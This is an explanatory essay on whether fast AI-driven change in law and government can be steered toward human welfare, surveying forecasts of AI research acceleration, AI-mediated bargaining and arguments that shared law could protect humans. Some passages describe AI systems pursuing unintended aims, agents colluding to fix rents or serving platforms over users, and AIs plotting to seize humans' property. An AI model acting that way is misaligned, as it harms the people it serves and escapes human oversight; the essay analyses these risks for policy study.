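# Whether fast AI-driven change in law and political institutions can be steered toward human welfare

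## What fast change in law and government would mean

Law and government usually change slowly. A parliament passes a statute, courts spend years working out what it means, officials learn to apply it, and voters reward or punish the legislators at a later election. Advanced artificial intelligence may change how people make, apply and enforce laws, and who has power over them, within years instead of generations. It is an open question whether people could steer such fast change so that it leaves them better off.

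Part of the dispute is about facts, since nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or how quickly courts, offices and firms will adopt it. The rest is about what would count as success. Even if two people agreed on every forecast, one who cares mostly about health and income might welcome an arrangement that another who prizes self-government would refuse.

Four terms need defining because people use them loosely. An *institution* is a lasting set of rules together with the bodies that make and apply them. Under property law, for example, a family can sell its flat to a stranger because a land registry records the sale and a court can enforce it if necessary. *Steering* means that people choose the direction of institutional change and can correct it when it goes wrong, as when a town council introduces a one-way system and scraps it after shopkeepers complain. *Human welfare* is how well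 people's lives go in terms of their health, income, security and freedom. Cutting the wait for a hip operation from two years to two months improves a patient's welfare. *Political power* is people's practical ability to choose, refuse and replace those who govern them and the rules they live under, for example by voting out a mayor over bus fares.

Welfare and political power overlap a little, since freedom counts towards welfare, but people can have one without much of the other. A well-run company town might give its residents good doctors, safe streets and high wages while the company alone writes the rules. The residents live well but have almost no control over how the town is run, so their welfare depends on the company choosing to maintain it.

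### Three routes from AI to institutions

New technology gives law new things to govern. For example, if a software agent orders goods that its owner never wanted, a court has to decide who pays. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, list much bigger cases: new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital beings, and claims to resources beyond Earth. Existing rules may not fit these developments, whether or not governments adopt AI themselves.

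Governments can also use AI to make and enforce law. A ministry can use it to draft regulations, a benefits office to decide claims, and a police force to search camera footage. For these uses, the state has to buy the system, trust it and connect it to government files, and officials can refuse.

AI can also shift who has power over law without any change to a constitution. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, clerks and workers who pay taxes. If AI does enough of their work, whoever controls it needs fewer people's cooperation. MacAskill and Moorhouse include AI-enabled autocracy and a takeover by whoever controls the most capable systems in their list of challenges.

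These routes affect each other (a tax office that runs on AI depends less on its officials), but change may happen faster through some than through others, which matters when interpreting the forecasts.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the best-known argument for very fast change. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold and each unit of that power does roughly ten times as much work at a given level of skill. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI's share is small, but once AI's effort rivals the human effort, the total grows at roughly AI's rate. They conclude that AI would then probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They think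 25-fold is an underestimate because it counts only growth in the number of AI researchers and leaves out improvements in their ability.

In one thought experiment, the twentieth century happens ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within one year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

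Even if AI sped up other kinds of change, thinking, learning, persuading and holding elections would take about as long as they ever did, a mismatch MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. If everything sped up equally, history would run faster but end in the same place. They compare the mismatch to a century in which technology develops at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They accept that AI advisers might help, but human brains and institutional calendars would still limit how quickly people could make good decisions, and trial and error over a lifetime would be far too slow. They don't claim that a fast century would be worse than a slow one.

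The argument depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that trends estimated in early 2025 will hold until AI matches human researchers. The second is that research effort will turn into working technology, and the authors themselves expect less of a speed-up where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Even if both assumptions hold, a century's worth of new technology would not immediately bring a century's worth of change in law, because people would still have to build, sell and use the technology.

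### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus on that last step. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that each stage has its own limits on speed, so the effects on society will unfold over decades.

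Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and work around the motor instead of just putting it where the steam engine had been. Organisations have to redesign work around AI too, and adoption is even slower where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. After failures like that, hospitals and regulators want evidence, which takes time to gather. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores show how well a model would do a job. A model can pass the bar exam, but most of a lawyer's work is different from answering exam questions. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so AI developers have to learn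 it on site, and only as fast as the work gets done.

They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean small. In their September 2025 guide to the essay, they added that it does not mean mundane or predictable either.

Business surveys so far support this view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected a productivity gain of only 1.4% over the next three. AI systems were much weaker in the years the executives were looking back on than they are now, so the reported lack of effect is poor evidence about the next few years. Still, Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust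 it*, described the same hesitation among companies in May 2026, when new systems were setting records.

Both pairs of authors think that human organisations are slow, but they disagree about whether this limits how fast AI can change things. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think it does, have much the stronger argument about AI as a tool of government, because a benefits office that does not adopt AI stays as it was. But an official's caution does not prevent a new weapon, or an attack on a hospital's computers by someone with a capable model, and law would have to govern these new things too. Power over law is harder to judge, because it depends partly on adoption across the economy and partly on what a handful of companies and states can do alone.

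### Where the evidence stood in late 2026

AI progress has sped up on tests of capability. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's task horizon, which is the length of task it can complete alone, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Pethokoukis reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks of about 16 hours in the spring of 2026. That is the upper limit of METR's tests, and METR warns that measurements in that range are noisy.

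A compressed century would need recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. AI already plays a large part in that research. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its own systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of the company's latest proposals. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research output does not rise in proportion to code, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the figure and estimated that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. At OpenAI, the share of research computing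 power that goes to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Whether all this feeds on itself is a separate matter, and Cunningham and colleagues worked out a condition for it in September 2026. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that would continue with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. It occurs when the product of three responses exceeds one:

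(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The first is set at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. The last is set at 6.5, based on the historical relation between computing power and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

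Nobody has measured that middle term directly. The paper makes a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers credited AI with a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over the 16 index points between a model from February 2025 and one from 2026, that gain comes to about 9% a point, compounded (1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4). The paper concludes that the loop is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would strengthen the conclusion. But 9% is an average over a period in which the return was rising, so the return for the latest models may well be higher. The paper does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

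METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal records. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On the company's own version of the capabilities index, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain.

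Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up rival developers. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also worries that the gain may be confined to tasks that software can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent jump look bigger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, the factor drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Progress at one leading company seems to have accelerated, but by an uncertain amount.

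This does not contradict the September calculation. Anthropic was adding staff and chips all year, which can double a company's pace even if its feedback loop would fade without them. But the margin looks thinner than it did. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's doubling. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers' labour is only about half of what produces better algorithms (experiments also need computing power), so AI must have multiplied that labour by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Because each discovery makes the next one harder, her final estimate is about ten times.

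A 15% gain per index point, compounded over the same 16 points, gives a gain of a little over ninefold. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the newest models have moved further up the index and because Cotra's figure is a gain in labour, whereas the condition concerns all research effort. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the report, and her figure rests on a chain of assumptions. It matches the gain of about twelvefold that Anthropic's staff report in informal polls, but METR regards those polls as very weak evidence.

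Anthropic's own position has changed. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven research that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on what it expects from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model fell short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that today's systems cannot build their successors without human involvement, but that systems in the near future might, as Freedom Bunker reported.

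So AI research is speeding up, while most executives in the survey had yet to see any effect on their own firms. Cunningham and colleagues have a model in which both stay true for some time. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, and show that narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. They expect a narrow acceleration first, in software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. Most of the work of government is hard to check, since there is no automatic test for whether a pension reform was fair or a criminal sentence just. On this evidence, legislators can expect to have new things to govern well before they have AI that is good at governing, although Cunningham and colleagues note that narrow gains may spill over into broader ones.

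### What speed does by itself

Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible, for several reasons, that if the acceleration does reach the wider world, the same changes would do more harm over five years than over fifty.

Fast change can make the transition more harmful. A worker whose trade shrinks over forty years can stay in it until she retires, and her children can learn another. If it shrinks over four years, she may lose her job while she still has a mortgage, at the same time as many of her neighbors. Some economists argue that the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing towns in the 2000s, did more harm because it happened so quickly. Regulators, legal frameworks and democratic procedures may also fall behind the technology, which lawyers call the pacing problem.

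Rapid change might give political elites a sharp but temporary increase in practical power, which they could use to capture institutions before anyone else catches up. Small technical leads could also become large differences in power between companies or between states. If AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, sudden jumps in capability would leave less time to build safeguards.

The paper is about something else, and it raises these possibilities in a short discussion at the end without testing them. The point about elites matters most for steering, because steering includes correcting mistakes. Regulators who have fallen behind can catch up later, but captured regulators may not want to, and the people who would have made them do so may no longer be able to.

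Institutions that lag behind AI can also hold it back. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a figure from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If such opposition spreads, forecasts of fast change could prove wrong for political reasons even where the technical forecasts are right.

People who take fast change seriously hold four main positions on it. Some think AI can itself improve institutions quickly, for instance through the collective decision-making tools that Forethought proposes. Others trust a shared body of law to protect people, even from much stronger AI, as long as the AI systems have reason to follow it. A more pessimistic group expects governments to stop serving people once they no longer need people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. A fourth group thinks AI should slow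 down first so that institutions can catch up.

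## The case that AI can make institutions better quickly

Optimists about fast change think AI would remove much of what would otherwise stop institutions such as courts and parliaments from keeping up. People would have less reason to fight over resources, agreements would be much easier to reach, and governments could do far more with the staff and time they have.

### A larger pool

Reforms often fail because they would leave someone worse off. A council that wants to build flats on a car park has to overcome opposition from the shopkeepers whose customers park there. A much richer council could pay the shopkeepers more than they would lose, so they would have little reason to object.

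Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, applies a similar idea to rival states and companies in a 2018 talk and a 2024 article, both titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The name comes from economics, where a change is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

Drexler starts with a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one party gains, the other loses. Growth of 50% changes little, because a party that seizes 90% of the larger stock still leaves its rival poorer than before. But he thinks AI could automate research and production so thoroughly that resources grow a thousandfold within the period decision-makers plan for. After that much growth, even a party left with a tenth of the total would be far richer than it is today.

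He also assumes that each doubling of a party's resources is worth about the same to it, which economists call logarithmic utility. A thousandfold rise in resources is about ten doublings, while moving from half the total to 90% is less than one. Trying to take 90% could start a conflict in which the party loses all ten doublings, so it does better to aim for a division that others accept as reasonably fair.

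The following numbers are an illustration, not Drexler's own. Two parties each hold half of 1 unit, and the pool grows to 1,000. If they share equally, each goes from 0.5 to 500, and its utility rises by ln(1,000), or 6.9. A party that grabs 90% ends up with 900, a rise of ln(1,800), or 7.5, which is about 0.59 more. Suppose that a failed grab leaves it with only what it holds today, a rise of zero. If *p* is the chance of failure, grabbing pays only when

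(1 − *p*) × 7.5 > 6.9

which means that *p* must be below about 8%. A party with linear utility, which values every extra unit as much as the last, would compare a gain of 899.5 with one of 499.5. It would accept any risk up to about 44%. The break-even risk for other sizes of pool comes from the same calculation:

| Pool grows from 1 to | Break-even risk with logarithmic utility | Break-even risk with linear utility |
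|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 4% | 44% |

So growth makes a party cautious only if abundance can largely satisfy its wants, as it can most people's wants for food, housing and medicine. A ruler who wants as much territory as possible is closer to the right-hand column, where the risk he will accept stays at 44% however large the pool becomes. Drexler admits that some goals fit his argument badly. He thinks people who care about status could accept abundance (in the talk, billionaires build starships and the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft), but he calls the desire for power over others "problematic".

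The argument also depends on how the growth arrives. In the logarithmic model, the extra 0.59 is the same in a pool of any size, and a larger pool increases only the amount a party could lose. If a thousandfold expansion came as seventeen successive rises of 50%, and a party whose grab failed lost only the latest rise, every decision would resemble the one in the first row of the table. Drexler says in a footnote that his argument needs decision-makers to face, in effect, a single choice about the whole expansion. They might face such a choice in a treaty signed before the growth starts, but they mostly don't in ordinary politics, with its annual budgets and regular elections.

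Even a cautious party will grab if it is strong enough to be almost sure of winning. The 8% deters a party only if the others can defeat a grab more than about one time in thirteen, and a state or company with a long lead in AI might face much less risk than that. Drexler replies that defences could become good enough that one party's wealth wouldn't threaten another's security. He says this is central to his hopes but doesn't argue for it in the article. He also argues in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that great uncertainty about AI and its military uses favours cooperation. A government that can't tell whether its risk of failure is 2% or 20% has a reason to hold back, although overconfident governments have started wars.

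Drexler's proposal for acting quickly is more practical. Officials don't take a thousandfold expansion seriously, so he wants people outside government to draft agreements now, using milder assumptions that officials find plausible. When events discredit the old plans, governments would have detailed alternatives ready to adopt. This partly answers the worry that human thought can't speed up along with technology, because people would have done the slow thinking beforehand, but it only works for problems they can foresee.

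### Cheaper agreement

People can fail to make a deal even when all of them would gain from it. The economist Ronald Coase explained this by transaction costs, the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing an agreement. If those costs were zero and everyone knew who held which rights, people would bargain to the most valuable outcome, whoever held the rights at the start. Coase meant this result, known as the Coase theorem, as a benchmark, not a description of real life.

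Suppose a pub could earn £300 a night by putting on live music on Saturdays. Ten households live close by, and each would accept £20 for a bad night's sleep, so the noise does £200 worth of harm. If the households have a right to quiet, the pub can pay each of them £25. Every household is then £5 better off than with silence, and the pub keeps £50. If the pub has a right to make noise, the households would have to offer more than £300 to stop it, but quiet is worth only £200 to them. The music goes ahead either way, and the starting right only determines whether the households are compensated.

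Suppose that arranging the deal costs each household £15 in time and irritation. The £150 total exceeds the £100 the deal would create, so nobody bothers. The council then has to make one rule for everyone, with no easy way to learn what the music or the sleep is worth. If AI agents could arrange the deal for 15 pence a household, the pub and its neighbours would make it.

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks AI could do this across much of public life. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), he imagines everyone having a personal AI agent that learns over many conversations what its user cares about and how much. The agents exchange offers in fractions of a second, hold payments in escrow and check that each side has done what it promised. For example, an agent acting for the parents of a child with asthma might set a high price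 for diesel lorries entering their street. A delivery firm's agent would then work out whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, the agents would drop the price to zero.

Krier thinks this would let local rules change within seconds, rather than after years of waiting for a council vote. He calls the change a move "from statute to thermostat". Rules on noise, parking and kerb space could keep adjusting. He would not open property and contract law to negotiation, because investors need it to be stable, and he would keep equal votes for questions such as the character of a neighbourhood.

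The pub example favoured the theorem by assuming that a household would pay as much to buy a quiet night as it would accept to give one up. If the households were poor, each might demand £60 to give up a night's sleep but be able to afford only £20 to buy one. If the households hold the right, together they want £600, the pub won't pay it, and the street stays quiet. If the pub holds the right, they can raise only £200, and the music plays. Whether the music plays, as well as who pays, therefore depends on who holds the right at the start.

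Krier accepts this. He calls the allocation of starting rights a constitutional choice, and would begin with the rights courts have already worked out and leave changes to democratic politics. He suggests public vouchers for agents, modelled on Swedish school vouchers, so that poor people don't go without representation. Vouchers would give the households a better negotiator, but the households would still have only £200.

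People can also bluff. Krier's remedy is a bargaining club, in which each household privately enters the lowest payment it would accept and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that households then do best by being honest, since exaggerating risks losing the deal and doesn't raise their own payment. That isn't quite right if every household has to agree, because the highest entry then sets the price. A household that enters £28 instead of £20 raises everyone's payment, including its own, and the pub still comes out £20 ahead. Making bargaining easier doesn't remove the reason to bluff, because people still know things about themselves that others don't.

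Krier's tougher remedy for people who name absurd prices is a regular tax on whatever value they claim. A homeowner who says his house is worth $10 million in order to block a development would owe tax on $10 million. This would probably work better than the club, but it isn't voluntary, since a public authority has to impose the tax.

Agents that can form groups instantly could also collude. Krier welcomes the idea of 10,000 residents joining forces in a nanosecond to set the price a factory must pay for its pollution. But landlords' agents could join forces just as quickly to keep rents high, and they might not need an explicit agreement if most of them run on the same few models. Regulators can use AI too, and Krier proposes automated auditing for related abuses such as corruption. But auditors can spot a secret agreement more easily than they can spot similar software reaching similar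 prices, and courts or lawmakers would have to decide whether the second is an offence under competition law.

It also matters whom an agent works for. In *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues agree that agents could cut transaction costs dramatically. They treat the demand for agents as derived, since people want an agent for what it gets them, and will accept a somewhat worse decision in return for less effort. Someone may knowingly take a slightly worse deal to avoid an evening of comparing tariffs. Firms design the agents and make money from them, and the economists think a lot will depend on whether an agent works inside one platform or across several. A lettings website that supplies an agent to tenants has interests that differ from theirs. Krier expects customers to abandon disloyal agents because switching will be very easy. That is plausible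 for agents that work across platforms, but much less so when the platform owns both the agent and the flats on offer, and tenants may never find out that they could have paid less.

Finally, someone has to enforce the bargains. Escrow and reputation can handle small ones, but Krier says the residents need a court if a haulage firm refuses to pay what it owes. He also leaves the handling of violence and catastrophic weapons entirely to the state, since nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen. His scheme therefore gives the state less to do, but people still have to trust it to do what remains.

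They may not be able to. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers cannot bind themselves, because no court above them can enforce their promises. The same difficulty affects any deal in which one side is growing stronger. In formal models of bargaining, this is called a commitment problem. Suppose a country that leads in AI promises its neighbour half the gains for thirty years. By year ten, it may be strong enough to stop paying. The neighbour can foresee this in year one, so it may race to build its own AI or try to obstruct the leader while it still can, even though both would be better off if the promise held.

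Krier answers that open records make theft visible and automated audits make corruption riskier. That would help mainly where voters, judges or other states can still punish a ruler who breaks his word. Forethought suggests in *How to Make the Future Better* that the United States look for ways to commit credibly to sharing benefits and respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that those countries feel less need to race. The commitment would be more credible if the United States handed over something valuable at the start, such as computing power or shares in its companies, because a promise to share later depends on its goodwill at that time.

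Funders have started to take seriously the idea that AI could make agreements easier to reach. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is already collapsing Coasean transaction costs and envisages agents that negotiate and verify agreements for the people they represent. *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, from the Cosmos Institute, describes a trial partly inspired by Krier's essay, which the institute also published. Agents at a gathering will introduce people with common interests, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. People at such an event have chosen to be there and mostly want to get along, so even a successful trial would be weak evidence that agents could settle a dispute between a developer and residents who want to stop the project.

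### Stronger government

Making it easier to deal with other people also makes it easier to pester them. A reader of Krier's essay pointed out that some transaction costs are useful, because taking trouble over something shows that a person wants it. Job applicants can now use AI to send out tailored CVs in bulk, which makes it harder for employers to find the right person. Courts and public offices can hear everyone who applies partly because the effort of applying keeps the number of applicants down.

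Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, focused on this problem in his *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023) to the United States Congress. His examples mostly involve people using AI legally. Cheap AI lawyers could overwhelm the courts. AI accountants could make everyone's taxes as complicated as a billionaire's. Agents could file and appeal requests for government records faster than an agency can answer them, disabling it the way attackers knock out a website by flooding it with traffic. The American drug regulator approves around 50 new drug molecules in a typical year, and Hammond doubts it could handle 500, let alone 50,000, under its present procedures.

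Hammond concludes that governments must adopt AI quickly and rebuild themselves around it. He gives the example of the roughly 30 lawyers who police competition across the American health industry. When they investigate a drug company, they may have to read tens of thousands of its emails. A language model could pick out the most suspicious ones for the lawyers to check, and Hammond is sure that the law firms on the other side already use such tools. But he thinks better tools won't be enough if procurement and administrative procedure stay slow, so he wants to reform government at what he calls the "firmware" level. Elsewhere, he also lists the civil service and the structure of agencies among the things to reform.

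In the essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Hammond describes what he expects if governments don't do this, in a scenario he calls informed speculation. By the early 2030s, the regulatory agencies America inherited from the New Deal, Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s, can no longer keep track of the economy. Overloaded courts sort disputes by type, and businesses take theirs to private AI arbitrators. Richer neighbourhoods buy their own security. He sees a small precedent in New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years and control over quality passed from a public commission to the ride-hailing companies.

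Krier and Hammond both start from a collapse in transaction costs. Krier assumes that a lean but reliable state will keep defining rights and enforcing deals. Hammond's scenario gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because people who can buy good private substitutes for public courts and police stop relying on the public ones, and perhaps stop wanting to pay for them. Private arbitrators can settle a dispute between two firms that signed a contract, but they can't protect a family that lives downwind of a factory and never signed anything.

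Hammond's best-known version of the argument is in *Ninety-five theses on AI*, a list that another blog reposted in 2025. One thesis is that Congress will need "a degree of legislative productivity not seen since FDR". Another is that an intelligence explosion is likely to cause state collapse or a change of regime even in the best case. Hammond doesn't promise that enough legislation would prevent collapse, though people sometimes combine the two theses as if he did.

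It is also unclear how far behind Congress is. Congress is passing fewer laws, but Sean Farhang finds in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* that those laws contain a growing volume of significant regulatory policy. This weakens the case that Congress is paralysed, though large, infrequent laws could still come too late for a technology that changes every few months.

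Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied to Hammond in *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain't one*. He agrees that institutions face upheaval but thinks Congress can't keep up. He wants Congress to get a few big things right and let the rest of the state react without it, though he adds that AI could raise Congress's output very quickly. His approach is more realistic than hoping for a second New Deal Congress, but it gives much discretion to officials, whom voters can correct only indirectly. Mowshowitz also isn't sure that high output is good in itself, since a slow Congress has protected Americans from some of the things governments did under Roosevelt.

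Better advice might help more than faster drafting. Ministers often decide badly because they are short of time, hear from few experts and can't check what lobbyists tell them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic defines powerful AI as a system that could run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. With even a small part of that capacity, a health ministry facing an epidemic could take one night to compare a hundred ways of closing and reopening schools. The opposition could put the same questions to its own AI adviser. If the two advisers agreed about the likely deaths and lost schooling, the politicians would be left to argue about which mattered more, which is the kind of question they are elected to settle.

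Several writers want people to build such tools before the most difficult decisions arrive. Zershaaneh Qureshi argues in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that if AI forces people to make graver decisions in less time, tools that help them think and coordinate are most useful when they come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people can't always leave these challenges to the more capable AI of the future, because some decisions may fall due before it arrives.

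Forethought's newsletter lists ways near-term AI could help groups coordinate, find deals that benefit everyone, work through disagreements and hold each other to account. These uses are modest compared with replacing a legislature, and people can try them one at a time and drop the ones that fail. One reader replied that a mediator all sides trusted to be neutral would matter more than faster negotiation, because the parties could then try deals that nobody attempts now. If so, whoever controls the mediator would have considerable quiet power over what the parties agree to.

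A minister would find it hard to know whether an AI adviser was honest and competent. Anyone can check its arithmetic, but not whether the pension reform it proposes is fair. It might also favour the company that built it, or tell the minister what he wants to hear. Comparing its advice with that of advisers from other companies would catch some of these faults, but not the mistakes that they all learned from similar data.

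Hammond and Mowshowitz disagree about how much vetting governments should do. Hammond argues that extra layers of process and oversight on public-sector AI raise the risk that government fails altogether. Mowshowitz accepts that needless delays do harm, but he thinks failure is inevitable without any such policies. The sepsis tool that failed in hospitals supports his view for uses where an error can hurt someone. Sorting subpoenaed emails is less risky because a lawyer reads whatever the model finds before anyone acts on it. It would make sense for governments to move quickly on work like this and slowly where errors can hurt people.

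### What the optimists need to be true

Ordinary people need AI agents that can compete with the best ones. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a hopeful essay about how the AI transition might go, points out that at least three companies take turns in the lead and that models anyone can download keep catching up. The author concedes that this account may not help much if AI improves very quickly. If a company's models sped up its research so much that rivals could not keep up, the company would have little reason to share its best models.

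Giving everyone an agent also doesn't ensure that both sides of a negotiation have equally good ones. Krier notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But unlike with phones, how well an agent negotiates depends on how good the other side's is. A reader of his essay worried that the rich would use stronger agents to cheat the payment systems and bribe anyone who pursued them. Vouchers would guarantee everyone a minimum, but the rich could still have stronger agents.

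People also need secure rights before they start bargaining, because anyone who can rewrite those rights has no need to bargain. Krier relies on existing law to secure them and on democratic politics to amend that law, yet he describes the political system as slow, captured and dysfunctional, and hopes that agents will repair it. The agents and the political system would each have to improve with the other's help, which could happen over a generation. He expects people to begin with agents that settle the office thermostat and household chores, to trust them with parking disputes once they have proved themselves, and only later to use them for planning a city. If AI compresses a century of technology into a decade, people might have to hand larger decisions to their agents before the agents had proved themselves on smaller ones.

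Trustworthy advice is the need that governments can most easily work on now. A ministry can run an AI adviser alongside its human staff for a year, record what each recommended and compare the results, at least for decisions whose effects show up that soon. It can also buy from more than one supplier and publish the advice it receives. None of this requires a thousandfold expansion or a new kind of market, and the ministry would learn which questions its adviser tends to get wrong.

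## The case that a shared law would protect people from stronger AI

Easier bargaining helps people only if someone upholds the rights they bargain with. Upholding those rights is harder if the other side is an AI system with its own goals and far more ability than any person. Some writers think people would still be safe, even without controlling the AI or sharing its values, as long as both lived under the same law. Similarly, a court can enforce a tenant's lease even if her landlord doesn't like her.

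In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares designing future robots (his term for AIs of every kind) with choosing a new country. He argues that most people would want neighbours who buy what they have to sell, offer good things cheaply and don't rob them. Hardly anyone would look for a country full of weak and stupid people, or pick one by how its inhabitants answer surveys about their values. Hanson therefore wants AIs to be able and law-abiding during the period before they become vastly more capable than people, so that both sides gain from trade.

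Once AIs are vastly more capable, people will have little to sell. Hanson compares people in that position to a retiree choosing a country to live in. She cares less whether the locals value her skills, but she still needs them to respect her property. If AIs keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, he expects people's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of a person's descendants alive among much richer neighbours.

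This plan suits a family with shares or land but does nothing for one that lives on its wages and has no savings when they stop. Secure property rights don't keep prices down either. Hanson recognises that richer neighbours might outbid people's descendants for houses with a sea view, and AIs could lawfully outbid them for farmland or electricity.

An AI that wanted people to flourish would be better still. One critic, in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, compares the gains from trading with the world economy to those from having a world economy that wants above all to please you. Hanson answers that such an AI would be much harder to get. He argues in *Chalmers Reply #2* that even trying to prove that AIs and all their successors will have benign values would take very strict controls, whereas people have long experience of enforcing contracts. A reader replied that property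 is only a convention. If so, the AIs would need a reason to respect it.

### Why AIs might uphold the law

Hanson's 2009 post doesn't explain why AIs would keep applying their law to people who could no longer defend themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who had doubted Hanson's claim, offers a reason. It argues that law works because a very large group commits to siding with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. Anyone who wanted to rob a weak minority would have to win over a majority in secret, and every recruit might report the plot.

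Suppose a hundred equally strong AIs live alongside people who have almost no power, and ten of the AIs plan to seize people's land. The other ninety may not care about people at all, but if the robbery succeeds, every AI learns that a strong group can loot a weak one. The forty least capable AIs might be robbed next, so any AI that fears being among them has a selfish reason to punish the first robbery. AIs that rely on property and contract law for their own dealings would also put that law at risk by robbing people.

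The essay describes two ways this protection could fail. A single AI stronger than all the others combined would have nothing to fear from them, and three AIs that together matched everyone else could arrange a plot much more easily than millions could. Law also weakens where an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else. AIs that robbed only humans could assure one another, fairly believably, that the looting would stop there.

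History gives this worry some support. European settlers in North America and Australia enforced contracts and land titles among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there, and the settlers' own property stayed secure. The essay proposes blurring the line between humans and AIs, with many kinds of AI, mixtures of human and machine, and plenty of trade and friendship between them. It advises strongly against separate laws for humans and AIs, since these would show exactly where the law's protection might end.

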